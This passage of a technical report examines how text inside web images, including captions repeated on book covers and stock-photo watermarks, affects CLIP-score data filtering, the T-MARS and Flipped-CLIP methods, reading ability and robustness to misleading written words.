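Results on CC12M, which was built without CLIP scores, fit this explanation. With 3 million pairs and a ViT-B encoder, training only on images with text instead of a random sample lowered ImageNet accuracy from 14.2% to 11.3%. On LAION-2B, the same change lowered it from 13.1% to 5.2%. But CC12M's captions also repeat less of their images' text, and the two datasets differ in other ways, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the difference comes from CLIP filtering.

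### Higher scores, worse training data

Lin and colleagues also trained models on the subsets they had chosen by how far the CLIP score fell without the in-image text. Again, the accuracies are for ViT-B on ImageNet:

| Fall in score when the text is removed | Average original score | 3 million pairs | 12 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (the score rises) | 0.319 | 12.3% | 27.7% |
| At least 0 | 0.339 | 7.9% | 21.1% |
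| At least 0.1 | 0.351 | 3.1% | 6.8% |
| At least 0.2 | 0.360 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| At least 0.3 | 0.376 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

(The published table with the last column's figures has "3M" in its heading, but the accompanying text describes it as the 12-million run, and the higher accuracies support this.)

The average CLIP score rises down the table while accuracy falls, so a filter that ranked these subsets by CLIP score would put the worst training data first. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern when they painted over only the words shared with the caption. Training on 3 million pairs whose score fell by at least 0.1 after this change gave an even lower accuracy, 1.8%.

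The CLIP score is still useful for removing captions that don't fit their images at all. Maini and colleagues report that keeping the top 30% of an unfiltered DataComp pool of 128 million pairs raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 27.3%. But when they started from 64 million LAION pairs, which had passed one CLIP filter, keeping only the top half by score didn't help. For the same amount of training, accuracy went from 20.4% to 20.1% with a ViT-B encoder and from 26.3% to 25.7% with ResNet-50. This may be because, once most of the mismatched pairs are gone, a high score more often reflects text in the image that matches the caption.

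### The T-MARS utility experiment

Subsets of real web data differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of text, so for *T-MARS*, Maini and colleagues made artificial versions of each kind of image-caption pair. They started with ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with their original titles and other descriptive text, then altered the images but kept the captions. For pairs without a visual match, they replaced the photograph with a random picture from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

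They defined the *utility* of a type of pair as the change in accuracy per million pairs added:

$$U = \frac{\Delta\,\text{accuracy}}{\Delta\,\text{samples (in millions)}}$$

Accuracy here is the zero-shot score on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, averaged over three training runs.

| Type of pair | Image | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Unrelated picture with the caption's title printed on it | −0.89 |
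| Mislabelled | Unrelated picture | −0.80 |
| Visual content only | Original photograph | +0.23 |
| Visual content and unrelated text | Photograph with four words from a random LAION caption | +0.24 |
| Visual content and matching text | Photograph with its own title printed on it | +0.27 |

The paper doesn't state the unit of accuracy, but the values make sense only if it is a fraction between 0 and 1. If so, adding 90,000 text-only pairs would lower accuracy by about 8 percentage points (0.89 × 0.09 ≈ 0.08), and adding 90,000 photographs with matching titles would raise it by about 2.4 points. These slopes apply only near the dataset sizes tested, because accuracy can't keep falling by 89 points for every million pairs.

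By this measure, text-only pairs were about as harmful as pairs with the wrong image, and text in photographs that matched their captions made little difference. Maini and colleagues also conclude that removing a bad pair helps about three times as much as adding a good one (0.89 divided by 0.27).

The negative values partly reflect the fixed amount of training. Every run had 600 steps of 1,024 pairs, or 614,400 in total, regardless of the dataset's size. With the starting set of 180,000 ordinary pairs, the model processed each pair about 3.4 times. Adding 90,000 text-only pairs reduced that to about 2.3 times, and a third of the training went to the new pairs. Even pairs that taught the model nothing would therefore have had negative utility. The experiment shows that text-only pairs waste a fixed amount of training about as badly as mislabelled ones, but not how much they mislead the model.

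The two groups of pairs also had different starting sets. Before adding the three kinds of pair with a visual match, Maini and colleagues put 90,000 text-only pairs into the starting set so that training would reward reading the printed words. Without them, the model could easily have treated those words as noise, which would have defeated the purpose of the test.

Even so, it is doubtful that the model learned to read. *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (2025) followed ViT-B/16 CLIP models during training on DataComp-1B and found that reading appeared abruptly after about 200 million samples, in runs of both 256 million and 1.28 billion samples. Maini and colleagues' models processed about 0.6 million samples. A model that can't read would produce much the same five results, because it would treat a picture with only a matching title as mislabelled and a title on a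 good photograph as a small blemish. Printed titles and a high share of text-only pairs may teach a model to read sooner than ordinary web data does, but Maini and colleagues describe no direct test of reading in this experiment.

This matters because CLIP's loss does less to make a model learn the visual content once the model can read the caption in the image, so matching text could do some harm even on a good photograph. The value of +0.27 suggests this effect is small, but it would be stronger evidence if it came from a model that had been shown to read. The captions also contained more than the printed title, so learning from the photograph could still lower the loss.

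### What text-heavy data improves

ImageNet tests object recognition, so it can't measure any benefit from learning to read. To look for one, Lin and colleagues used BLIP, a vision-language model that can answer questions, write captions and match images with text. They pre-trained it on different sets of 3 million LAION-2B pairs, then trained it further on each task. The TextVQA task consists of questions about text in photographs, and TextCaps contains photographs whose captions require reading. VQAv2 and COCO mostly test visual content.

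| Pre-training images | TextVQA accuracy | TextCaps caption score (CIDEr) | TextCaps retrieval | COCO retrieval | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without text | 13.7 | 41.5 | 31.8 | 50.0 | 71.2 |
| Random sample | 15.4 | 53.7 | 56.3 | 48.9 | 71.1 |
| With text only | 19.1 | 92.1 | 70.1 | 42.9 | 68.9 |
| Score falls by at least 0.3 without text | 18.4 | 91.1 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 64.2 |

CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions people wrote. The retrieval columns give the percentage of captions for which the model ranked the right image first.

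Compared with the random sample, pre-training BLIP only on images with text raised TextVQA accuracy by 3.7 points and greatly improved the TextCaps captions, but lowered COCO retrieval by 6 points. Pre-training only on images without text improved COCO retrieval by about 1 point and barely changed VQAv2 accuracy, while TextCaps retrieval fell by more than 24 points. Text-free data therefore brought BLIP little visual benefit and made it much worse at reading. The further training on each task may have hidden some of the visual benefit, which was clearer in the CLIP runs.

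Training on increasingly text-dominated images doesn't keep improving a model's reading. TextVQA accuracy peaked at 21.1% with training on pairs whose scores fell by at least 0.2 when their text was removed, then dropped to 18.4% with the most extreme subset. On TextCaps retrieval, training on the ordinary set of images with text worked better than training on any of the more selective subsets.

Images with text may do less harm when a model learns without captions. Fan and colleagues used a method called DINOv2 to train an image encoder on MetaCLIP images without their captions, then connected it to a language model to answer questions. When they trained only on the half of the images that contained text, the average score on questions about text and charts rose from 26.8 to 33.2. It rose to 40.4 when they trained only on charts and documents, which made up 1.3% of the images. A CLIP model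 of the same size, trained on the full image-text data, scored 36.1.

Scores on questions that depend mainly on visual content barely changed, from 56.4 with all images to 55.6 and 56.2 with the two restricted sets. Scores on general questions were unaffected by the first restriction but fell by 2.1 points with charts and documents alone. Every encoder was trained on 2 billion samples, so the one trained on charts and documents processed each image roughly 77 times. The encoders were trained without captions, so they couldn't learn to use text in an image as a shortcut to matching its caption. The results support the view that the harm in CLIP depends on the captions, but only indirectly, because question answering with a language model is a different test from zero-shot classification.

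### Does each CLIP model teach the next one to read?

If a CLIP model that reads text in images favours pairs whose captions repeat that text, the next CLIP model trained on the data it selects could read more. Filtering with the new model could then strengthen the effect again. Lin and colleagues propose the first step of this loop. As evidence, they compare OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, an open-source version trained on LAION-2B, a dataset filtered with OpenAI's model.

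The text-spotting scores below are from their test with single words on blank backgrounds.

| Model | Training data | CLIP-score filter | Text-spotting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 400 million pairs | No | 0.317 |
| OpenCLIP | 2 billion LAION pairs | Yes | 0.368 |
| DataComp medium | 128 million pairs | No | 0.268 |
| DataComp large | 1.28 billion pairs | No | 0.338 |

OpenCLIP has the highest score, as the feedback hypothesis predicts. But the model trained on the large DataComp pool, which no CLIP model had filtered, also scores higher than OpenAI's. CLIP filtering therefore can't be the only cause of a high score.

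Dataset size could explain much of the difference. Between the two unfiltered DataComp pools, the score rose by 0.070 with ten times as much data. If the score grows with the logarithm of dataset size, the fivefold increase from OpenAI's data to LAION-2B would add about 0.049, close to the actual difference of 0.051. The match may be a coincidence, since the slope comes from only two models. DataComp's rules also specify a more detailed image encoder for the large pool (ViT-B/16 instead of ViT-B/32), which may make text easier to read.

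Training length is another confound. *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* also compared 114 public CLIP models and found a relationship between reading and general accuracy similar to the one in its own runs. A model trained for longer or on better data may therefore read more text only because it is better overall. OpenCLIP did beat OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet, 66.6% to 63.3%. However, the large DataComp model complicates this explanation because it reads more than OpenAI's CLIP by this measure but reached only 45.9% on ImageNet.

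The scores may not be comparable, because cosine similarities from separately trained models don't share a common scale. A model that gives higher scores to most pairs would also score higher here. The published figures cover only matching words, with no mismatched words for comparison. The words also came from LAION-2B captions, which may favour OpenCLIP. The peer-reviewed version of the study by Lin and colleagues, published in 2024, leaves this table out of the main text.

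Controlled runs are better evidence that the training data affects reading. Each run trained a model with the same ResNet-50 design on 3 million CC12M pairs. The text-spotting score was 0.121 for the model trained on images without text, 0.186 for the one trained on a random sample and 0.220 for the one trained only on images with text. A CLIP filter that increased the share of images with text could therefore make a model trained on the filtered data read text more.

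Selecting for captions that repeat words in the image had a less consistent effect. Among images with text, a higher share of repeated caption words didn't raise the text-spotting score. Lin and colleagues suggest this may be because the captions in those subsets were shorter. Selecting pairs by how far their CLIP score fell when the text was removed did raise the text-spotting score. A filter based on the ordinary CLIP score selects for matching text less directly, so its effect on reading is probably smaller.

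Westerhoff and colleagues compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data and found that written words misled the model trained on filtered data more easily. This supports one turn of the loop, but showing that the effect grows would take at least two. Researchers could filter the same pool separately with a CLIP model that reads text in images and one that reads little of it, then train identical models on equal numbers of pairs from each result. They would use the new models to filter the original pool again and repeat the training. If the gap in reading grew in the second round, the loop would be strengthening itself. If the gap stayed the same, filtering would add a fixed amount of reading to what models already learn from the web.

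## Should dataset builders remove, mask or keep images with text?

For a general-purpose CLIP model, the best-supported choice is to remove image-caption pairs in which only the text in the image matches the caption, and to keep most other images with text. Deleting every image with text protects a model much better against misleading words, but the model learns little about reading text. In the one large experiment that compared the two, blurring the text did worse than deleting the images.

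### Five procedures

The simplest procedure is to delete every image that contains text. This needs only text detection, which finds where text is in an image, not text recognition, which also reads it. Cao and colleagues ran a detector called CRAFT on 1.1 billion image-caption pairs and deleted about 410 million, leaving a set they call Filter-0.7B.

A narrower rule deletes an image only if its text matches the caption. In *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, Radenovic, Dubey and colleagues (2023) delete an image and its caption when text-recognition software detects text with a confidence of at least 0.8 and at least five characters of it match the caption. This rule keeps a photograph with an unrelated web address printed on it, but deletes a photograph of a wine bottle with "vintage" on its label if the caption is "vintage wine".

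Blurring keeps every image-caption pair but alters the images. To make Blur-1.1B, Cao and colleagues shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels and blurred the detected text until a person couldn't read it.

T-MARS (Text Masking and Re-Scoring), a method from Maini and colleagues, hides the text in an image only while an existing CLIP model scores the image-caption pair. The new model then trains on the original image, including its text.

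*The Devil is in the Details*, from a ByteDance team, describes *Flipped-CLIP*, which mirrors the whole image from left to right. This method also changes the image only for scoring, but it doesn't need a text detector. OpenAI didn't train CLIP on mirrored images, so the model reads mirrored words poorly. One image-caption pair in the paper, whose caption is the title and author of *The Life of Charles Jared Ingersoll*, scores 0.404 normally and 0.152 when the image is mirrored.

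### T-MARS on three images

T-MARS takes a pool of image-caption pairs and works through these steps:

1. A text detector called FAST draws a box around each piece of text in every image.
2. The software fills each box with the average colour of the pixels around it.
3. A CLIP model computes the *masked score*, which is the CLIP score between the masked image and its original caption.
4. The filter keeps the pairs whose masked score is at or above the median for the pool, which is about half of them.
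5. The new model trains on the original, unmasked images of the pairs that remain.

The next table applies these steps to the fishing boat and book cover from the earlier CLIP-score filtering example, and to the wine bottle. The scores are invented.

| Image | Caption | CLIP score | Masked score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing boat, no text | "our last morning in Cornwall" | 0.27 | 0.27 | Keep |
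| Book cover with a small drawing of a boat | "The Harbour Master" | 0.30 | 0.24 | Drop |
| Wine bottle with "vintage" on the label | "vintage wine" | 0.33 | 0.29 | Keep |

Filtering at the median masked score, 0.27, keeps the boat and the bottle and removes the book cover. An ordinary CLIP-score filter with a cut-off of 0.28 would remove the boat and keep the cover. Deleting every image with text, or every image whose text matches its caption, would keep the boat but remove the cover and the bottle.

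The boat image could still be removed, because its caption is vague. For the DataComp benchmark, Maini and colleagues replaced the median with a fixed cut-off of 0.281, which would remove the boat too. That number is also the top-30% cut-off for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, so if they used that model, masking the text reduced the filtered set from about 38 million pairs to 25 million.

### Which images the filters get wrong

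Maini and colleagues checked T-MARS against the 500 LAION pairs they had sorted by hand. It removed 95 of the 103 pairs in which only the text matched the caption, and kept 46 of the 96 in which both the text and the visual content matched. It also removed 76 of the 234 images that contained no text and matched their captions.

| What matches the caption | Pairs | Kept after deleting images with matching text | Kept by T-MARS |
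|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 103 | 8% | 8% |
| Both the visual content and the text | 96 | 22% | 48% |
| The visual content, in an image without text | 234 | 99% | 68% |
| The visual content, in an image with unrelated text | 49 | 89% | 71% |
| Nothing | 18 | 100% | 29% |

Text-only pairs made up 21% of the sample before filtering and about 3% after either filter. The filters differ more in the other rows. The masking filter dropped the 76 images without text because their captions scored poorly and its rule is to drop half the pool. Masking can't have lowered their scores, since there was no text to mask. Dropping half the pool also removed most of the pairs in which nothing matched the caption, which a text-match filter can't find.

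In this sample, deleting matching text kept about 297 pairs whose visual content matched the caption, while T-MARS kept about 239. Maini and colleagues nonetheless found that T-MARS produced better models.

Part of the explanation may be that text recognition worked less well outside the sample. The text-match filter removed about 35% of the 500 sampled pairs, but only 13.6% of the pairs in the larger LAION pools used for training. The paper describes these proportions as similar, though the first is more than twice the second. If roughly 40% of LAION images contain text that matches the caption, as the sample suggests, the filter missed most of them in the larger pools. The training comparison may therefore have tested T-MARS against a poorly working text-match filter.

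The masked score isn't a perfect measure of visual content either. The paper shows examples that the text-match filter removed and T-MARS kept. Most are products, such as a basketball shirt, a fruit-flavoured soda and a shower gel, whose pictures are useful even without the words. But one is the novel *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*, captioned with its title and author. The detector may have missed some letters, or CLIP may have matched the cover's design to the title.

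### Accuracy on ordinary images

The medium version of DataComp provides 128 million pairs and fixes the amount of training, so a smaller filtered set simply repeats more often. These are the results for ViT-B/32 models:

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 million | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| CLIP score, top 30% | 38 million | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| The same, plus similarity to ImageNet images | 14 million | 29.7% | 32.8% |
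| Deleting images with matching text | 34 million | 29.4% | 34.3% |
| T-MARS | 25 million | 33.0% | 36.1% |
| T-MARS and C-SSFT | 23 million | 33.8% | 36.2% |

T-MARS beat CLIP-score filtering by 5.7 points on ImageNet. The 6.5-point gain in the abstract comes from combining T-MARS with C-SSFT, another filter from Maini and colleagues, which does not deal with in-image text. C-SSFT trains an existing CLIP model a little further on a cleaner dataset, averages each pair's score over that training, and drops the pairs with the lowest averages.

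The combination's lead of 0.1 points over T-MARS in the 38-task average is probably noise. In *The Devil is in the Details*, the average varied with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points across at least ten models trained on the same data. T-MARS's lead of 3.3 points over CLIP-score filtering is much too large to be noise.

T-MARS also improved accuracy on pools from LAION. With 64 million pairs and a ViT-B/32 encoder, ImageNet accuracy was 20.4% without further filtering, 23.1% after deleting images with matching text and 25.8% with T-MARS. Keeping the half of the same pool with the highest ordinary CLIP scores didn't help. Since both filters kept half the pairs, the gain came from hiding the text before scoring.

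The benefit of T-MARS grew with the pool, from 0.2 points at 2 million pairs to 2.7 at 16 million and 5.4 at 64 million. Maini and colleagues infer from this that filtering matters even more at large scale, but the trend may not continue for long. All these models trained on at most 128 million samples, and the best was well below OpenAI's CLIP in accuracy. Cao and colleagues trained on about 11 billion samples. Deleting all images with text raised their smaller model's ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 points, from 68.66% to 70.77%, but their larger model's by only 0.3, from 75.99% to 76.29%. Cao and colleagues expect the gain to shrink as models grow, because the deleted data is more useful to a larger model. They used a different filter, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a builder with a large training budget shouldn't expect a 5-point gain.

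The evidence that Flipped-CLIP raises accuracy is weaker. The ByteDance team compared it with the ordinary CLIP score, using each to keep between 10% and 90% of a DataComp pool. Flipped-CLIP did better when 40% or less of the data was kept, most clearly at 10% and 20%. Each result comes from a single trained model.

The team's full method for DataComp medium keeps pairs with a mirrored score of at least 0.19, then applies several steps unrelated to text. Its models averaged 36.2% over the 38 tasks and 31.8% on ImageNet. T-MARS matched that average with a much simpler procedure. Yet *The Devil is in the Details* lists masking text before scoring among the methods the team tried without much success, though it gives no figures. Masking may have helped little because mirroring already weakens CLIP's reading.

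The team also got inconsistent results when it moved methods developed on DataComp's medium pool to the large pool. A builder who wants to use any of these filters on billions of pairs would have to test it at that scale.

### Resistance to misleading words

The largest benefit of deleting images with text is protection against typographic attacks. Cao and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 models for the same number of steps on four versions of their data and tested them on ImageNet-Atr, where every picture has the name of a wrong class written on it.

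| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Atr |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.66% | 35.73% |
| Random 0.7 billion pairs | 68.18% | 35.72% |
| 1.1 billion pairs with the text blurred | 68.34% | 45.78% |
| 0.7 billion pairs without text | 70.77% | 68.78% |

Deleting images with text raised accuracy on the attacked pictures by 33 points. The gain was just as large for the bigger ViT-L/14 model (accuracy rose from 41.50% to 74.55%), whereas the gain on ordinary pictures shrank with model size.

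Blurring the text raised accuracy on the attacked pictures by only 10 points and didn't improve it on ordinary ones. This is surprising, because both filtered sets relied on the same detector. Cao and colleagues don't explain the gap in detail, but two causes are plausible. If the detector finds a book's title and misses the author's name, deletion removes the whole image, while blurring leaves the name legible, so a blurred set could contain far more readable text. Blurring also turns a text-only pair into a picture unrelated to its caption, which wastes training as a mislabelled pair does.

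Lin and colleagues built a public dataset with much stricter rules. They began with LAION-2B, removed every image in which text-recognition software found text, and kept pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and a high score for visual appeal. After they removed near-duplicates, about 107 million pairs remained, or 5% of the original. Roughly 900 million LAION-2B images contain no detected text, so the later steps removed far more of these images than they kept.

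They trained a CLIP model from scratch on this set and compared it with larger public ones:

| Model | Training pairs | Text-spotting score | ImageNet | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-free subset of LAION-2B | 107 million | 0.163 | 52.6% | 44.3% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 400 million | 0.317 | 63.3% | 52.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 2 billion | 0.368 | 66.6% | 56.5% |
| DataComp large, unfiltered | 1.28 billion | 0.338 | 45.9% | 43.7% |

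The text-spotting score fell to about half of OpenAI's. ImageNet accuracy was also about 11 points lower, but the small dataset is a more likely cause than the missing text. In the same group's runs with sets of equal size, text-free images gave better ImageNet accuracy than a random sample. The text-free model also beat the unfiltered DataComp model, whose training set had twelve times as many pairs. The table doesn't show how accurate a text-free model would be with 2 billion pairs, and LAION-2B may not contain enough good text-free pairs to test this.

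It is unclear how well T-MARS protects a model against misleading text. The filter keeps many images whose text matches both the caption and the visual content, and a model can learn to read from those. The published accuracy tables include no pictures with misleading words, so high accuracy there doesn't show that a model trained on the filtered data will ignore a misleading sticky note.

### What the model stops learning

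Deleting images with text also removes most pictures of signs, documents, packaged goods and shopfronts. Cao and colleagues accept this, and argue that reading is a separate problem from visual understanding and belongs in a text-recognition model. This is reasonable for a system that can run both models and combine their results. It is less useful for a shop's product search that uses one embedding per image, because the name on the package may be the only difference between two items.

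Deleting only the images whose text matches the caption might seem like a compromise, since other images with text remain. But it removes the very pairs that teach reading. Lin and colleagues also pre-trained BLIP on images whose text shared no words with the caption. The second row of this table adds that result to the earlier ones for two tests that require reading:

| Pre-training images | TextVQA accuracy | TextCaps retrieval |
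|---|---|---|
| Without text | 13.7% | 31.8% |
| With text, but no words shared with the caption | 14.0% | 38.1% |
| Random sample | 15.4% | 56.3% |
| With text only, whether or not it matches | 19.1% | 70.1% |

The models trained on images with non-matching text read only slightly better than the one trained on images without text. So the narrower deletion rule probably reduces reading ability nearly as much as the broad one, at least if text recognition catches most of the matches. T-MARS should reduce it less, because it keeps about half of the pairs in which both the text and the visual content match the caption. This is a guess based on the make-up of the data, since the 38-task averages don't separate the tasks that need reading.

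Dataset builders can restore some reading ability with only a small loss in ImageNet accuracy. The ByteDance team noticed that models trained on filtered data were bad at recognising digits, and suspected that the CLIP-score filter had removed most pictures of numbers. They used a vision-language model to find images with digits and added 1.6 million of them back. Average accuracy on recognising handwritten digits and house numbers rose from 12.2% to 30.4%. ImageNet accuracy fell from 32.9% to 31.8%, because the added images took up part of a fixed amount of training.

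This suggests that a builder could remove text-only pairs and then add back the kinds of text the model will need, such as street signs or product labels, instead of applying one rule to all text. The digits are an easy case, though, since there are only ten of them. Learning to read arbitrary words would presumably take many more examples.

### The cost of finding text, and other scripts

The procedures differ in how much computing they need. Flipped-CLIP needs almost no extra computing because it scores a mirrored image instead of the original. The procedures from T-MARS and from Cao and colleagues require text detection on every image. Deleting matches requires text recognition, which Maini and colleagues, who developed the competing T-MARS method, estimate takes about ten times as much computing as detection. Lin and colleagues ran recognition on nearly 2 billion images, so it's feasible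 at LAION's scale, but they describe their filter as costly to scale up.

Text recognition is slower and less accurate. Maini and colleagues show images in which the software found the text but misread it, and so missed its match with the caption. Better recognition software exists, but they considered it too expensive for web-scale data.

When Radenovic and colleagues inspected their filter's results, most of the failures involved non-English text. They suggest using multilingual software in future work. More than half of LAION-5B's pairs don't have English captions, so these failures could matter a great deal for a multilingual model. If a filter removed English book covers and kept Thai ones, the model might learn to read Thai titles while largely ignoring English ones.

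Detection should work better across scripts, because a detector only has to find writing, not read it. The experiments here don't measure this, and a detector trained mainly on Latin letters could still miss other scripts. Flipped-CLIP would do little to hide text that looks the same in a mirror from a model that can read it. Examples include the word "MOM" in capitals and some Chinese characters, such as 中 (middle) and 山 (mountain).

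### What dataset builders do now

Most of the experiments above date from 2023, and removing in-image text doesn't appear to have become a standard step since. *HQ-CLIP* (2025) groups recent work on image-text datasets into two strategies, filtering pairs and improving captions, and neither is aimed at text in images. The filters usually keep the 10% to 30% of pairs with the highest image-text similarity, while MetaCLIP balances its data by how often words occur in the captions.

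*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 public models. Their training datasets include DataComp, MetaCLIP2-2.5B, DFNDR-2B and Google's WebLI-10B, which has 10 billion pairs in 109 languages. Models trained on LAION are still common, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* describes LAION's CLIP-filtered sets as the usual starting point for reproducing CLIP with open data.

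DFNDR-2B builds on data filtering networks (DFN), which are CLIP-type models trained to choose data. Such a filter could treat text better or worse than OpenAI's CLIP. If its training captions describe what the images show, it might give a lower score to a book cover that matches its caption only through the printed title. If they are ordinary web captions, it would probably learn to favour matching words as CLIP did. A more accurate model isn't always a better filter. When the ByteDance team replaced OpenAI's CLIP with a much more accurate model, the ImageNet accuracy of a model trained on the selected data fell from 31.7% to 29.5%.

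Improving captions, or *recaptioning*, is a way to keep an image with text without rewarding the model for reading it. A vision-language model could replace "The Harbour Master" with "a book cover with a drawing of a small boat", and the pair would then teach something about boats and books. But many vision-language models read text well, so the new caption might just as easily include the title. Some recaptioning methods that *HQ-CLIP* lists, such as CapFusion and VeCLIP, use both the image and the original caption, so the title could also be copied from the original caption.

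There is a little evidence on how recaptioning compares with removing text-only pairs. Maini and colleagues report that T-MARS did about as well on average as a DataComp entry that replaced noisy captions with synthetic ones, and beat it by more than 2 points on ImageNet. The synthetic captions came from BLIP, an older model, so newer captioning models might do better.

Builders can also edit captions for scoring only, much as T-MARS edits images. In *Devil in the Number*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) removed numbers and bracketed text, such as "(View 18 of 50)", from captions before computing the CLIP score. Models trained on the top 30% of pairs by this score from DataComp's small pool reached 4.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 5.0% for the ordinary score. The paper's headline improvement of 3.6% is relative, from 5.5% to 5.7% on harder variants of ImageNet. These differences are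 too small, and the models too weak, to justify adopting the method.

Researchers could easily measure whether recaptioning reduces the overlap between captions and the text inside images. They could run text-recognition software on a set of images and count how many of the detected words appear in each image's old caption and in its new one. If fewer appeared in the new captions, training would reward the model less for reading text, while images of signs, documents and products would stay in the dataset.

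## What do watermarks and stock-photo text leave in datasets and generators?

A watermark can lead a classifier to associate the mark with an unrelated class, lower the CLIP score of an accurate caption, or teach an image generator to draw the mark. Researchers have measured the effect on classifiers directly. For generators, the best-known evidence comes from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI. Dataset builders filter out some watermarked images, but their detectors miss many marks and mistake a lot of ordinary text for watermarks.

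### Watermarks that go with a class

Some ImageNet photographs carry watermarks in Chinese characters, and earlier studies found that these watermarks tend to appear on images in the class "carton". A network trained on ImageNet can therefore learn to treat Chinese characters as a sign of a carton. The network learns from class labels alone and responds to how the characters look, so it doesn't read text the way CLIP does.

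Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested whether the marks affected other classes too. They took 998 ImageNet images and added a random string of seven Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits. They ran the clean and watermarked images through 20 networks trained on ImageNet. For each class, they calculated $A$, the probability that a random watermarked image gets a higher output for that class than a random clean one. If the mark makes no difference, $A$ is 0.5. Since a mark can also lower an output, they measured sensitivity as

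$$d = \max(A,\ 1 - A)$$

The Chinese characters had a much stronger effect than the other three scripts. They raised the outputs for "carton", but also for classes such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no obvious connection with writing. The classes that responded most to the other scripts included "web site" and "book jacket", for which text is a reasonable clue. In one network, GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 class outputs were sensitive to the Chinese characters.

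The difference between scripts may come partly from size. At the experiment's font size, seven square Chinese characters would span almost the whole image, while seven Latin letters would take up perhaps half as much space. But size alone wouldn't explain the known link with cartons.

These sensitivity scores don't measure how often the model picks the wrong label, because the output for "broom" could rise every time the characters appear and still stay far below the output for the right class. Bykov and colleagues cite *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022), which found that performance dropped by an average of 10.6% when transparent Chinese watermarks covered ImageNet's test images.

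The sensitivity can carry over to new tasks, because engineers often keep a trained network fixed and train only a new final layer. Bykov and colleagues did this with DenseNet-161 and a different set of photographs. When they left out the 0.5% of its features that responded most to Chinese characters, the new classifier became much less sensitive to those characters. They could leave out up to 10% without a significant loss of accuracy.

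A watermark that spells a class name tests something closer to CLIP's reading. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, compared three image encoders on ten ImageNet classes. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a small classifier on its embeddings, using images that carried their own class name as a transparent watermark. They then put the name of a wrong class on the test images. This is how many percentage points of accuracy each classifier lost:

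| Picture | Watermark | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | "husky" | 42 | 16 | 0 |
| Goldfish | "church" | 24 | 12 | 0 |

These losses are larger than a typical watermark would cause. Zaigrajew and colleagues chose pairs that caused large losses, and they trained with matching watermarks to make the classifiers more sensitive. Each class also had only 50 test images, so a 42-point loss amounts to 21 cat images. The CLIP model was larger than the other two, so the difference between it and SigLIP 2 may partly reflect size.

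The result for DINOv2 is more informative because the class names were just as useful to its classifier, yet wrong names didn't hurt its performance. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest the reason is that DINOv2 learns from images without captions. Jenq and Shen's product searches are consistent with that explanation, since titles written on photographs barely changed DINOv2's results. But the networks in *Mark My Words* also learned without captions and still became sensitive to watermarks. Training without captions may stop an encoder from learning what words mean, but a network can still learn to use a mark that appears with a particular label.

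Zaigrajew and colleagues also tried to remove the watermark from the embedding. They looked for a direction $v$ that represents the watermark, then subtracted the part of the embedding $h$ that lies along it:

$$\bar{h} = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

The most successful method compared the embeddings of clean and watermarked copies of the same images, then removed the main direction in which they differed. With SigLIP 2, it recovered 96% of the accuracy lost on cats and 85% of that lost on goldfish, without lowering accuracy on clean images. A linear classifier was much better at detecting the "church" watermark, but removing its direction recovered only 31% of the loss on goldfish. This suggests that a direction that detects a watermark well may work poorly for removing it, but the evidence is thin because a 12-point loss on goldfish is only six images.

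### When a site name matches the caption

A stock-photo watermark usually names the agency, while the caption describes the scene. According to the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Getty puts a caption in the alt-text of each picture's web page, and its captions range from long, detailed descriptions to short, generic ones. If a caption doesn't mention the agency, the watermark doesn't improve the match between image and caption, and it can lower the CLIP score, as other irrelevant text can.

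The next table again treats an embedding as the sum of a visual part and a written part, with invented scores. The written part has half the weight of the visual part, and its similarity is 0 with the first caption and 0.15 with the second.

| Caption of a boat photograph | Score without the watermark | Score with "Dreamstime" across it |
|---|---|---|
| "fishing boat at sunset" | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| "fishing boat at sunset, Dreamstime stock photo" | 0.26 | 0.30 |

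With a cut-off of 0.28, the watermark causes the filter to drop the photograph with the better caption and keep the one whose caption names the site. The same could happen if a vision-language model writes new captions that mention the watermark, so dataset builders who plan to recaption images have a reason to deal with watermarks first.

Stock photos had a high pass rate in Hong and colleagues' audit, so any loss of score doesn't seem to keep them out of filtered datasets.

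A site name also gives CLIP less to learn from than a book title does. Suppose 328 of the 32,768 images in a training batch carry the same site's mark, and their captions all name the site. Reading the mark narrows the choice of caption from 32,768 to 328, which lowers the loss for that image from about 10.4 to 5.8 (the natural logarithms of the two numbers). To lower it further, the model has to use something else in the picture. Reading a title that appears in only one caption could bring the loss close to zero. If the captions don't name the site, the mark helps only to the extent that they share some other feature, such as a stock-photo style.

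### Why a generator draws the mark

An image generator learns to produce whole pictures, including any marks on them, whereas CLIP only has to learn what helps match images with captions.

Stable Diffusion, the generator in the Getty case, starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. The High Court describes this as sampling from a probability distribution that the model has learned from its training data. If a mark often appears on training pictures with a certain kind of caption, the generator is likely to reproduce it for similar prompts.

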